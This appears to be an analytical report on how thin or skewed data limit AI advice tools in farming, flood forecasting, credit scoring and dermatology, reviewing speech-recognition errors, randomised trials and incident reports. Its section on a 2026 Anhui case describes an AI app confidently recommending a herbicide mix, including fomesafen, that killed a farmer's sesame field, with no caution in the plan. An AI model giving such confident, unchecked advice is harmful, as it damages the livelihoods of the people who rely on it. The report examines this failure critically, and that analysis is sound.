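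The audit recommends giving women's messages more weight in training. If women sent 15% of the messages, each would have to count as much as 5.7 of the men's for the two groups to have equal influence. Extra weight helps with topics that women already ask about, but not with topics that no woman in the log has raised. Recruiting more women would help more, and the researchers suggest aiming for 30% to 40% female participation within a year or two.

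Some failures can also be found from logs alone. Farmers who got a poor reply sometimes rephrased the question and sent it again, so a service could count how many users repeat a question within a few days. This would detect vague or irrelevant answers but miss a confident recommendation of the wrong chemical, because the farmer has no reason to ask again.

Query logs are much better at supplying questions than answers, and the shortage is now of agronomists' time rather than farmers' questions. Digital Green has drawn on more than 2.2 million farmer queries from several countries to build its collection of expert-checked answers. By April 2025 it had 5,000 checked question-answer pairs for Bihar, or about one for every 440 of those queries.

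### Mushrooms, mosquitoes and money

Voice services can distort a question before the language model receives it. Hindi speakers may pronounce the English word "mushroom" as "mushraum". One of the AIEP services transcribed this as the similar-sounding "machchharon", which the translation model turned into "mosquitoes". The service then searched its farming documents for mosquitoes and gave an irrelevant reply. The Hindi word for paddy is spelled "dhaan" or "dhan" in Roman letters, and with some spellings it was translated as "money" by both Google's model and that of Bhashini, an Indian government language programme, though Collis and colleagues rate these models among the best available.

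Skew is a plausible cause. Collis and colleagues point out that such words are common in farming but uncommon in general use, so a recogniser trained mostly on news and everyday conversation would have few examples of people talking about growing mushrooms. Hindi has abundant data overall, so an overall shortage isn't the cause. They trace the mushroom error convincingly from step to step, but they don't report whether adding farm recordings to the training data removes it, which would settle whether skew is the cause.

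A better model might also avoid the error without new data. People don't transplant money, so a system that considers the whole sentence could recover the right word. Some language models now take speech directly and can already combine translation and answering for Hindi and Swahili. Errors also accumulate when several models run in sequence. If five models each handle 97% of questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, only 86% of questions pass through all five without an error.

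Digital Green and its partners Karya and Gooey.ai collected 275 hours of speech in Gikuyu, a language of central Kenya, from more than 500 farmers and validated 76 hours of it. They used the recordings to further train an existing speech recogniser, which became the best available for Gikuyu at the time. This is good evidence that a shortage of recordings had limited earlier ones.

When the team connected the recogniser to a translation model, the results were much worse, probably because of inconsistent spelling marks. Written Gikuyu puts a tilde over some i's and u's to show a different vowel, but writers sometimes use another mark instead. The reference transcripts used only the alternative mark, while some recognisers used only tildes or added extra marks. A Gikuyu reader can work out what the writer meant, but the translation models' output differed substantially depending on the marks.

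Gikuyu has no standard spelling for the models to learn, so another 275 hours of speech wouldn't fix this. The developers could instead convert every transcript to one convention before translating it. The mismatch also affects scoring, because a transcript with tildes can be correct Gikuyu and still differ from the reference.

### A sesame field in Chuzhou

The best-documented crop loss comes from Anhui province in eastern China. The fullest account, 凤凰网's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), carries a report by Litchi News, whose reporter read the farmer's conversation with the app.

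The farmer, a 67-year-old surnamed Wu who lives near the city of Chuzhou, had been using an AI app for more than a year to ask when to spray and fertilise. He was doubtful at first, but the answers seemed thorough, and he gradually began to follow them completely. According to Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds*, on 10 July 2026 he asked about weeds in his rice, then how to deal with weeds and insects in his sesame at the same time, adding that he wanted to spray by drone.

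The app produced a complete plan with two herbicides and two insecticides. Wu mixed them and had a drone spray the whole field. By the next day the sesame seedlings were dying faster than the weeds. He lost 150 mu (10 hectares) of seedlings. 凤凰网's *67岁农民大伯误信AI推荐除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026) puts the expected loss at about 150,000 yuan, or 1,000 yuan per mu.

One of the herbicides was fomesafen, which farmers use against broad-leaved weeds in soybeans. Sesame is also broad-leaved. Agricultural technicians told the reporter that farmers can use fomesafen around some other crops if they aim it at the weeds, but that spraying it over the whole field will kill the crop. Asking for a drone therefore made a bad recommendation worse, because a drone covering the whole field can't aim between the plants.

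When Wu asked the app what had gone wrong, it named fomesafen. He had never noticed the small print at the top of the conversation, which warned that AI output may contain errors and that users should check it. He said one sentence of caution in the plan itself would have prevented the loss.

Wu could also have called Anhui's free agricultural helpline. 新浪网's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026) reports that its staff give advice on choosing pesticides and that township technicians can visit fields. AI advice services are usually justified as help for farmers who have nobody else to ask, but Wu did have someone to ask.

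### Did thin data kill the sesame?

Little has been published about weeds in sesame. A survey of China's main sesame areas, reported in *我国芝麻田杂草防控现状及建议* (刘, 赵 and colleagues, 2024), found 86 weed species and only 15 herbicides in use, and broad-leaved weeds were generally hard to control. The researchers blame a weak research base and a severe shortage of suitable products. A model with little information on sesame might well give a recommendation meant for soybeans, which have been written about far more.

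That explanation is plausible, but two others fit the facts about as well. The app's customer service told the reporter that the software has no knowledge base of its own and combines public information from the web. They also said the company would look for the page responsible. If a web page recommended fomesafen for sesame, the cause was faulty data, and more pages of the same quality would not have helped.

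The model may instead have had enough information and failed to use it. The app identified fomesafen as the cause as soon as Wu described the damage. His description was a large hint, but the app could evidently connect fomesafen with the death of a broad-leaved crop. Checking the plan against that fact before he sprayed could have saved the field without any new data about sesame.

Someone with access to the app could tell these explanations apart by asking the same question many times about soybeans, sesame and other minor crops, with and without a reliable sesame guide in the prompt. Thin data would be the likely cause if the dangerous answers were concentrated among the minor crops and disappeared when the guide was supplied. If the model still recommended fomesafen for sesame with the guide in the prompt, the cause would be something else. Outsiders can't run this test with confidence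 because, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654*, nobody has publicly confirmed which product or model was involved. 新浪网 names an app, but the other accounts do not.

### Why a year of good advice proved so little

Wu's trust grew naturally, as almost anyone's would after a year of useful answers. But a run of good answers puts only a loose limit on the rate of dangerous mistakes. If a service makes a dangerous mistake in 3% of its answers, a farmer who asks 100 questions still has about a 5% chance of seeing none. So 100 good answers in a row make a rate well above 3% unlikely, but they are quite compatible with a rate of 1% or 2%.

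Even that limit applies only if the next question resembles the earlier ones. Wu describes asking mostly about when to spray and when to fertilise. A poor answer about timing might reduce his harvest by a few percent, which he probably wouldn't notice. The July question was about which chemicals to mix for a minor crop, where one wrong ingredient can kill every plant. His experience with timing questions told him little about whether to trust an answer about mixing chemicals.

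One bad answer can also cost him far more than a good one earns. If each good answer is worth 500 yuan to him, 99 of them are worth 49,500 yuan, about a third of what he lost in July. An adviser that was right 99 times out of 100 would have left him about 100,000 yuan worse off, though he would have been satisfied with it for most of that time.

A warning printed on every conversation can't help much with this, because it is the same for a harmless question about sowing dates and a dangerous one about herbicides. A farmer who has seen it above a hundred good answers has learned to ignore it, or never read it. A specific warning on the rare risky answer would be more informative, but the software would first have to recognise that the answer was risky.

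### Kenyan crops and Indian trees

*Western AI Models “Fail Spectacularly” in Farms and Forests Abroad* (Chandran, 2026) describes how the scientist Catherine Nakalembe tried to map crop types in western Kenya. She had plenty of satellite images but couldn't use AI to analyse them, because the existing data didn't cover local crops. She put cameras on the helmets of dozens of volunteers, who collected more than five million images in two weeks. She then trained a model to recognise maize, beans and cassava.

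Here Nakalembe identified the missing data, collected them and trained a model on them. Chandran's short account gives no before-and-after scores, so it doesn't show how much the new images helped. Nakalembe's diagnosis is still much better informed than an outsider's guess about a chatbot.

Five million images also contain less information than five million independent ones would. The 50 volunteers average about 7,000 images each per day, and pictures taken seconds apart often show the same field. The route also affects which fields appear, as it did in the roadside helmet-camera dataset that Zaytar and colleagues corrected. Helmet cameras are a cheap way to reduce data scarcity, but someone still has to take them away from the road to photograph other fields.

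It is harder to tell why a tree-detection model reportedly missed more than half the trees in Maharashtra, in western India. Public datasets of individual trees seen from above come mostly from Western countries, so the cause may be a lack of Indian examples. The model could also have missed the trees because they were only a few pixels wide in the images, which local labels would do little to fix. Thin data is only a possible explanation until someone trains the same detector on Indian trees and tests it on the same images.

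### No rate without a denominator

Outlets in several languages have covered the sesame case, but it is still one case. The AI Incident Database lists three reports of it, at least two of which go back to Litchi News. Retelling has also introduced errors. The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer’s entire sesame crop* (2026), from Malaysia, gives the area correctly as 10 hectares and dates Wu's first contact with AI to 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops* also has the area about right, but it refers to "months of successful advice" where the Chinese report gives more than a year, and its machine-translated source garbled the names of the chemicals.

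The largest error is in an official collection of incidents. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026) gives the area as 150 acres instead of 150 mu, which is six times the correct figure. A researcher who added up crop losses from such entries would be using faulty data.

Even an accurate collection of cases couldn't show how often AI advice ruins a crop, because the share of failures that gets reported is unknown. Suppose farmers in one country ask chatbots 10 million farming questions in a year, and one ruined field makes the news. That single report is consistent with a failure rate of one in 10 million questions if every ruined field is reported, or one in 1,000 if only one ruined field in 10,000 is reported.

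The cases that get reported are also unusual. Journalists are more likely to cover ten hectares of crops that die overnight, especially if a chat log names the chemical, than a slightly poorer maize harvest. News reports don't count the fields that good advice saved or the crops that farmers lose to bad advice from pesticide dealers and neighbours, so they can't show whether a farmer is better off with the app.

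The companies and charities that run the services hold the logs, so they could estimate how often the answers are dangerous by having agronomists review a random sample. If a sample of 3,000 contained no dangerous answers, the true rate would probably be below one in 1,000. At five minutes an answer, the review would take one agronomist about six weeks. It would still miss advice that is sound in general but wrong for a particular field, because the logs contain little information about the field.

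## Field trials of digital farm advice

A field trial measures what happens on farms after people receive advice, whereas an accuracy test scores the advice itself. In a randomised trial, researchers offer the advice to farmers chosen at random, then compare everyone they offered it to with everyone else in the trial. With enough farmers, the two groups start out much alike in soil, wealth and skill, so a later difference comes from the advice or from chance, and statistics can estimate how large a difference chance alone would be likely to produce.

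Field trials normally average the results over all the farmers who were sent the advice, including those who ignored it. Suppose a service correctly advises 1,000 farmers to spread lime, which makes acidic soil less acidic, and following the advice would gain each of them 300 kg of maize. The service would score 100% on an accuracy test. But if 400 farmers never open the message, 300 can't find or afford lime and 200 read the message after planting, only 100 farmers gain anything, and the average gain is 30 kg. Economists call that average the intention-to-treat effect.

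Official recommendations can also be a poor standard for judging advice. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, notes that Kenya's agriculture ministry based its recommended fertiliser amounts on maximising yields, and that the most profitable amount for farmers was considerably lower. A chatbot that accurately repeated the official amounts would therefore cost its users money.

### Six text-message experiments

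*Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) reports six trials of text messages sent to maize farmers in Kenya and Rwanda between 2015 and 2019. All six programmes promoted lime, and four also recommended particular fertilisers. Three organisations ran the programmes: KALRO, Kenya's public agricultural research body; the non-profits Innovations for Poverty Action and Precision Development (IPA/PxD), working together; and One Acre Fund, a social enterprise that sells farm inputs on credit.

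| Programme | Farmers | Followed the lime advice without messages | Odds ratio for following it (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KALRO, Kenya | 773 | 12% | 0.87 (0.53 to 1.42) |
| IPA/PxD 1, Kenya | 1,897 | 25% | 1.15 (0.86 to 1.54) |
| IPA/PxD 2, Kenya | 5,890 | 30% | 1.31 (1.10 to 1.56) |
| One Acre Fund 1, Kenya | 4,884 | 10% | 1.38 (1.14 to 1.67) |
| One Acre Fund 2, Kenya | 32,572 | 32% | 1.15 (1.08 to 1.22) |
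| One Acre Fund 3, Rwanda | 82,873 | 4% | 1.17 (1.04 to 1.32) |

The odds are the share of farmers who follow the advice divided by the share who don't. In the first One Acre Fund trial, 10% of farmers who received no messages bought lime, so the odds were 1 to 9. The messages multiplied the odds by 1.38, which raised the share to about 13%.

The KALRO trial's interval is so wide that it contains 1.19, the combined estimate for all six trials, even though the trial looks like a failure on its own. The differences between the trials could be due to chance. A reader who counted four significant results and two insignificant ones might wrongly conclude that text messages work in some places and not in others.

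Across all the recommended inputs, the messages raised the odds of following the advice by 22%, or about 2 percentage points. The effect had mostly faded a season later unless the organisation sent more messages. In the four trials that surveyed farmers, the share who knew lime's purpose rose by 8 percentage points, so most of those who learned about lime evidently didn't buy it.

The researchers measured purchases through discount coupons and One Acre Fund's order records. Surveys of the same programmes showed larger effects for lime. In one trial, 17% of the farmers who said they had used lime but had not redeemed a coupon named a shop that hadn't stocked any, compared with 9% of other lime users. Some farmers could have bought lime elsewhere, so the true effect probably lies between the two measures.

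Most of the programmes based their lime advice on soil tests from the surrounding area rather than the farmer's own plot. In places where they recommended lime, only 68% of soil samples were below pH 5.5, the usual threshold for maize. Recommending lime where it wasn't needed probably did little harm, because farmers spent less than a dollar extra and had little risk of using too much. Thin data matter more for herbicides, where a wrong recommendation can do more harm. Telling farmers more about the local soil tests or the exact amounts to buy had no detectable benefit.

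Fabregas and colleagues estimate that benefits could be 46 times costs at large scale, but they did not measure yields, so the figure depends on agronomists' estimates of how much the inputs add to a harvest. Kremer sits on the board of PxD, which partly funded the research.

### Fertiliser advice for a single plot

Two trials in northern Nigeria measured yields. In both, extension officers used an app to work out fertiliser recommendations for each farmer's plot, while the comparison group got the standard recommendation for the whole area.

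The first app, RiceAdvice, recommends which fertilisers to use on rice, how much and when. The trial enrolled 700 households in 35 villages in irrigated areas of Kano state. *One Size Fits All?*, the 2021 paper on the trial, reports that the app's advice raised yields by 7% and profits by 10% without increasing total fertiliser use. The yield gain was about 250 kg per hectare, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 10 to 490 kg.

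Another group got the same kind of advice, plus the recommended fertiliser for free. According to AfricaRice, the research centre that developed the app, this group's yields rose by 730 kg per hectare, or 20%, and its profits by $275 per hectare, even after counting the cost of the fertiliser. The gain was nearly three times as large as for farmers who had to find and pay for the fertiliser themselves, although the advice would get the same accuracy score in both groups.

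In *Digital Extension, Price Risk, and Farm Performance*, Oyinbo, Chamberlin and colleagues tested a similar tool for maize, Nutrient Expert, with 792 households in 99 villages. The tool does not need a laboratory soil test. An extension officer enters past yields, manure use, soil colour and texture, plot size and local prices, and a model estimates how much the crop will respond to each nutrient. Agronomists had already calibrated the model with data from trial plots in the region.

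VoxDev's *Customised information improves agricultural extension uptake in Nigeria* (2022), a summary of the results, reports average gains of 19% in yield and 14% in net revenue after two years, with farmers using 25% more fertiliser. Spending on fertiliser rose significantly only among farmers who also received information on how much their returns could vary with prices. The summary describes the effects as rather small.

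Personalised advice has not always beaten general advice. *Impacts of personalized picture-based crop advisories* (2024) found that personalised advice in India and Kenya did not significantly improve agricultural outcomes compared with generic messages. Oyinbo and colleagues cite a trial in Tanzania where plot-specific recommendations raised yields only when farmers also got a subsidy. The Nigerian tools may have done better because an officer brought the advice in person, but one of the Kenyan text-message trials found no extra benefit from adding a call from a field officer.

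### What an average hides

Suppose an app advises five farms to plant early with a high dose of nitrogen. Four have deep soil, and their yields rise by 10%. The fifth has shallow sandy soil, which was missing from the app's training data, and its yield falls by 30%. If each farm normally harvests 1.5 tonnes per hectare, the first four each gain 150 kg per hectare and the fifth loses 450 kg. The average gain across the five farms is 30 kg per hectare, or 2%.

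If a trial's results included only the average, the app would look like a modest success, and a ministry might recommend it to everyone. If the app gave no advice to farms with sandy soil, the average gain would be 8%.

The loss on sandy soil would be easier to detect than the average gain. The Nutrient Expert team calculated that it needed 244 households per group to detect a 25% change in yield. Halving the size of the effect quadruples the number needed, so detecting a 2% change would take about 156 times as many households, or 38,000 per group. If yields vary as much on sandy soil as elsewhere, detecting a 30% loss there would take about 170 households with sandy soil per group, or about 850 households per group in total if a fifth of them have it. At that share, the Nigerian trial's groups of 264 would each have included only about 53 households with sandy soil.

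To split trial results by soil type, researchers need to record soil type at the start and choose the comparison in advance. If they try 20 splits after the harvest, they can expect about one to look significant at the usual 5% level even if the advice has no effect on anyone.

*The value of forecasts* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 trial of monsoon forecasts in Telangana, India. The researchers randomly assigned 100 villages to receive a forecast, 50 to receive an offer of insurance and 100 to receive neither. The forecast came about 40 days before the rains, early enough for farmers to change crops or rent more land. It put the likely start of the monsoon between 11 and 19 June and warned of a dry spell after it (J-PAL, *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*).

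Every farmer in the forecast villages got the same prediction of when the monsoon would arrive. A late monsoon usually means a worse season, so whether the forecast was good or bad news depended on when the farmer already expected the rains. Burlig and colleagues had asked farmers about their expectations beforehand and used the answers to divide them into three equal groups.

| Farmer had expected | What the forecast implied | Land cultivated | Farm output | Farm profit |
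|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early monsoon | A worse season than expected | −22% | −25% | −40% |
| Roughly the forecast date | Nothing new | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| A late monsoon | A better season than expected | +21% | +22% | −6% |

A trial that reported only the average change in land cultivated would have shown almost no change, because the first and last rows nearly cancel out. The difference between those two groups is very unlikely to be due to chance. The profit figures are much less certain, and the one in the last row is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

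Burlig and colleagues think the floods that hit the area in July broke the link between planting more and earning more. J-PAL reports that when they left out farmers whose land had flooded, profits rose by about $493 for those who had expected a late monsoon and fell by $341 for those who had expected an early one. They had not planned this comparison, and the estimates are imprecise.

The results for the farmers who cut back cast doubt on the claim that a good forecast helps everyone. These farmers earned about $400 less from farming than similar farmers without the forecast, and only about $80 more from other businesses. Food consumption per person rose by 7% on average across all the forecast villages, but Burlig and colleagues estimated the effect on well-being for the three groups together, so it is unclear whether the farmers who cut back benefited.

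A larger trial in Odisha, in eastern India, found that the value of advice also depended on the weather. In *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) offered a randomly chosen half of 13,675 rice farmers a free phone service with weekly recorded advice and a hotline for questions. Two of the four researchers work for PxD, which developed the service with the state government.

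Yields rose by 1.74% and total harvests by 4.12% on average. In areas where heavy rain had submerged fields, harvests rose by 9%. Where too little rain fell, the chance of losing more than half the crop fell by 21%. Where rivers flooded suddenly early in the season, the service made almost no difference. Many of these estimates are imprecise, but the overall gain in harvest held up better in statistical checks.

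Cole and colleagues calculated that measuring the effect on profits precisely would have taken a survey about ten times as large. They also tried satellite estimates of yield, which need no interviews. These showed a gain in the first year but none in the second, probably because the team had mapped each farmer's main plot only at the start, and farmers later changed how much of it they planted.

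### Trials of AI chat advisers

None of these trials tested a chatbot that writes its own answers. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published results on yields or profits from randomised trials of AI chat advisers. *The use of artificial intelligence in food and agriculture systems* (Lakshminarayan, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 51 studies and found little evidence on whether AI farming tools work. It also found that low-income countries and smallholders were under-represented.

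Several trials are under way. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate et al., 2025) describes the design of a trial of FarmerChat in Kenya. The AEA RCT Registry, where the American Economic Association lists randomised trials, has an entry for a trial of the same app in Ethiopia, titled *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026). *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) outlines a trial of a different chatbot in Nigeria.

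| Country | Villages | Farmers or households | What the trial compares | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 600 | 3,000 | FarmerChat or not, with or without a motivational video | March 2027 |
| Ethiopia | 317 | 2,600 | Extension officers trained on FarmerChat, officers who also sign up farmers, or neither | January 2028 |
| Nigeria | 240 | 1,680 | Four versions of chatbot advice, three of them explaining risk | December 2027 |

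J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a pilot in Kenya that runs until January 2027, with a full trial to follow. In Kenya, the main outcomes are farmers' use of advice, knowledge and farming practices, while yields and income are secondary. In Nigeria, yields and profit margins are among the main outcomes, but every group gets a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one is better than having none.

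The Ethiopian trial can reliably detect only changes in farm revenue of about 21% or more. If FarmerChat raised revenue by 4%, about as much as the phone service raised harvests in Odisha, the result would probably not be statistically significant, even though the app had helped. The trial is more likely to detect whether farmers adopt new practices, but the smallest change in fertiliser use it can reliably detect, 3.5 percentage points, is still larger than the 2-point effect of the East African text messages.

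AI weather forecasts have reached far more people. According to PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, about 38 million farmers in 13 states received AI-based monsoon forecasts by text in 2025. In Odisha, PxD randomly chose some areas to receive voice calls as well. Because areas with and without calls both received the forecast, comparing them can show whether a call adds anything to a text message, but not whether the forecast itself helped.

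### What a trial cannot tell

The Telangana trial covered 250 villages but only one forecast and one monsoon. The forecast was right about 73% of the time in tests on past years, and it was right in 2022, so the trial measured how farmers respond to a correct forecast. Farmers who rent extra land because of a wrong forecast could lose the rent and the seed. Adding villages in the same year would not show how often that happens or how much they lose.

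Results from one place may not hold in another. The text-message trials are reassuring on this point because six programmes run by different organisations had similar effects. But all six advised maize farmers in Kenya and Rwanda about much the same inputs, so they provide little evidence of how cassava growers would respond to a diagnosis from a photograph.

Trials are also slow. Fabregas and colleagues published results in 2025 on messages that farmers had received from 2015 onwards, and the RiceAdvice results appeared about four years after the last season. The Kenyan FarmerChat trial lasts about a year and a half, and a developer could easily replace the language model more than once in that time. The results will cover a mixture of versions if Digital Green updates the app during the trial, and an outdated version if it doesn't.

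In an amendment that the AEA RCT Registry published in April 2026, the researchers also added sessions for farmers in 100 of the 300 FarmerChat villages to share experiences and give Digital Green feedback. This may improve the app, but if Digital Green acts on the feedback during the trial, the app being tested will change before the trial ends.

Some findings should still hold when the model changes. Farmers will still lack cash for fertiliser and forget messages after a season. The Nigerian chatbot trial may also produce a lasting result, because developers could make any model explain the range of possible returns. The rate of wrong answers, however, is likely to change with each update.

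Trials of this size would also miss rare disasters such as the sesame loss in Chuzhou. About 1,500 farmers in the Kenyan trial will have FarmerChat. If bad advice destroyed the crops of one user in 1,000 each season, the trial would contain about three such losses over two seasons, too few to distinguish from losses to drought and pests.

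## Evidence from rivers, credit, medicine and fisheries

Other sectors also have thin data, and researchers in some of them have studied the problem for longer than those in farming. Most rivers have no gauge. Some borrowers have short credit records because few lenders have dealt with them. Collections of skin photographs come mostly from light-skinned patients, and many fisheries record the catch but never survey the fish left in the sea. River models trained in well-recorded places have worked much better in other places than maize yield models have, and evidence from the other three sectors helps explain why.

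### Flood forecasts for rivers without gauges

A stream gauge records how much water passes a point on a river. Forecasters normally need years of these records to calibrate a flood model to each river. Only a few per cent of the world's watersheds have a gauge, and richer countries tend to have far more public records. In *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn from gauged rivers and forecast floods on ungauged ones. Most of the team worked at Google, and the model became part of a free public warning service that covers more than 80 countries.

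The model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. This suits rivers because today's flow can depend on snow that fell months ago. For each river, the model receives the past year's weather over the land that drains into it, a seven-day weather forecast, and fixed facts such as elevation and geology. The river's own flow is not an input, so the model can run where nobody measures it.

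The team used 152,259 years of records from 5,680 gauges, or about 27 years per gauge. They divided the gauges at random into ten groups and scored the model on each group after training it on the other nine. They also kept the test years out of training.

They compared the model with GloFAS, the European Union's global flood-forecasting system, on floods of four sizes. A five-year flood is one that a river reaches once every five years on average. The table shows how often the AI model had the higher F1 score for same-day estimates.

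| Size of flood | Gauges where the AI model did better | Gauges where it did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| One-year | 64% | 65% |
| Two-year | 70% | 73% |
| Five-year | 60% | 73% |
| Ten-year | 49% | 76% |

Ties are common in the last row, probably because 27 years of records contain only two or three ten-year floods. For floods with return periods of up to five years, the AI model's forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's estimates for the same day. GloFAS had an advantage in this comparison because its developers had calibrated it on some of the test gauges.

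So the model carried over to rivers it had not trained on, but its forecasts are still far from reliable. For five-year floods, its average F1 score ranged from 0.46 in the Southwest Pacific to 0.21 in South America, where GloFAS scored 0.15. If a model's precision and recall were both 0.21, about four in five of its warnings would be false and it would miss about four in five floods.

The scoring method also ignores consistent over- or underestimates of flow. Nearing and colleagues calculated the five-year flood separately for observed and modelled flows, and counted a hit when both crossed their own thresholds within two days of each other. Suppose a river's real five-year flood is 1,000 cubic metres per second and a model halves every flow. The model's five-year flood would be 500 cubic metres per second, so its flows would cross that threshold on the right days and it would get a perfect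 score. The method is a reasonable way to test warnings that flow is unusually high for that river, but it doesn't show whether a forecast of the water level at a particular house would be right.

The scores above are probably too optimistic for a region with hardly any gauges, because they come from tests that divided the gauges into groups at random. A left-out gauge can therefore be a few kilometres downstream of one used in training. The study also included harder tests that left out whole continents, climate zones or unconnected river systems.

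Users can at least get a rough idea of how accurate the forecasts will be on an ungauged river. A second model predicts from a watershed's geography and climate whether the forecasts will be better or worse than average. It was right 73% of the time at gauges it had not trained on. The forecasts tended to be better in small, wet watersheds than in large or dry ones.

Later studies have mostly tried to improve on this approach. Pooling data from many rivers seems to help. *AIFL* (2026) describes LSTMs trained on many watersheds as more accurate than conventional models calibrated to one region. Its own model trains first on reconstructions of past weather and then on weather forecasts, which contain errors that the reconstructions don't. *Fine Flood Forecasts* (2025) is about training a global model further on local data. The margin over GloFAS is less certain. In *Toward Routing River Water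 in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), an LSTM scored about the same as GloFAS on a general measure of flow, including in river basins left out of training, though its inputs and training goal differed from those in the Google study.

Flow predictions can't be checked on a river with no records. *Historical hydrometric context and explainable multi-horizon evaluation of a GloFAS-derived discharge product* covers Babahoyo, a flood-prone city in Ecuador for which the researchers could not obtain a continuous flow record. They trained and scored their models on GloFAS's output instead, so a model that copied all of GloFAS's errors would get a perfect score. The researchers state that their evaluation measures how well one model imitates another.

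### Borrowers with short credit histories

A US credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall badly behind on a debt, based on their past borrowing. Lenders say that people with few past loans have a thin file. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) asked whether the scores are less accurate for low-income and minority mortgage applicants and, if so, whether the cause is the formula or the records.

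The credit-scoring study used the credit reports of 50 million anonymous consumers. Its main measure is the AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random person who later defaults as riskier than a random person who doesn't. A score that ranks people at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. The widely used VantageScore 3.0 had an AUC of 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. Its AUC was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income applicants.

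A lender never learns whether a person it rejected would have repaid, just as an agronomist never learns whether advice that no farmer followed would have worked. Blattner and Nelson therefore used applicants' later payments on credit cards, car loans and home-equity loans as a substitute. The substitute is rough, since only 42% of approved applicants who fell at least 90 days behind on one of these also fell behind on the mortgage.

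To test the formula, the researchers built their own models from 365,000 applicants' records and tried two repairs. The first was to train a separate model for each group, in case the signs of trouble differ. The second was to give both groups equal weight, in case the larger group dominated training. The table shows the AUC for models built with XGBoost, a machine-learning method.

| Model | Non-minority | Minority | Gap |
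|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore alone | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 |
| One model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| A separate model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
| One model, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

Neither repair narrowed the gap by more than 0.001. The separate models also relied on similar variables, so the same things seem to predict default in both groups.

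Differences in applicants' credit records explain more of the accuracy gap. VantageScore's AUC was 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Past defaults and having only one type of loan also made files less informative. Together, these differences account for 46% of the accuracy gap between minority and non-minority applicants and 53% of the gap between income groups.

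Most of the remaining gap is among people with no past default. Adding records of payday loans did not reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suggest that these groups' incomes may be less stable, which would make a first default harder to predict from any record. If that is right, longer credit histories would close only about half of the gap.

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, dispute the conclusion that better models can't help. Their machine-learning model had an average AUC of about 0.91 on a national sample, compared with 0.85 for a conventional score. The gain was largest for young, low-income and minority borrowers, which they attribute to better predictions from poor records such as thin files.

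The two findings conflict less than this suggests, because a better model can improve predictions most for the people with the worst records and still predict their behaviour less well than everyone else's. In the table above, moving from VantageScore to one XGBoost model raised the AUC by 0.066 for minority applicants and 0.058 for non-minority applicants. The XGBoost model's predictions for minority applicants were better than VantageScore's for non-minority applicants, but a gap of 0.047 remained between the two groups under the new model.

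*Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), the latest comparison of better models and better data, started from a conventional model with an AUC of 0.865. Machine learning added 0.018, information from applicants' bank accounts added 0.003, and the two together added 0.020. On these figures, the better model raised AUC six times as much as the better data.

But the sample contained few people with little or no credit history, the group that bank records should help most. Zhao and Cochran acknowledge this and expect that a more representative sample would have shown a larger benefit from the bank data. JPMorgan Chase and Capital One funded the work. Testing bank data on this sample is like judging a new source of crop images only on large fields, where the old images were already good enough.

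Even the estimate of how many US adults had no credit record was wrong for a decade. In 2025 the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, cut its much-cited figure for 2010 from 25.9 million to 13.5 million, according to American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was*. Most of the difference moved to the group with a record but no score. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) puts the current figures at 7 million adults with no record and 25 million with files too thin to score.

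Blattner and Nelson also simulated what lenders would do if credit scores were equally precise for every group. The approval rate for minority applicants rose from 37% to 45%, closing about half the gap with non-minority applicants, whose rate was 55%. For low-income applicants it rose only from 35.7% to 36.5%, against 53.5% for others. More precise scores helped lenders recognise some good risks they had been rejecting and some bad risks they had been approving, so better data did not help every applicant with a thin file.

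Thin credit files tend to stay thin, because a person who can't get a loan can't build a record of repaying one. Similarly, a company that avoids a farming district because its model works badly there doesn't receive the photographs and questions that could improve the model.

### Skin disease on darker skin

Many AI models can estimate from a photograph whether a mark on the skin is cancerous, but most public image collections show light skin or don't record skin type. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, which pooled the results of earlier studies, found that the AUC was 0.07 lower on darker skin, so a model that ranked 90 of every 100 pairs of harmful and harmless marks correctly on light skin would rank 83 correctly on darker skin. Accuracy was highest in specialist clinics and lowest with smartphone images, the kind farmers usually take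 of their crops.

The gap between skin types is hard to measure in a single collection because so few images are labelled with skin type. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* cites a survey in which only 2.1% of images had a recorded skin type. At that rate, a collection of 10,000 images would have 210 labelled images, and if a tenth of those showed dark skin, the tester would have 21 images of dark skin.

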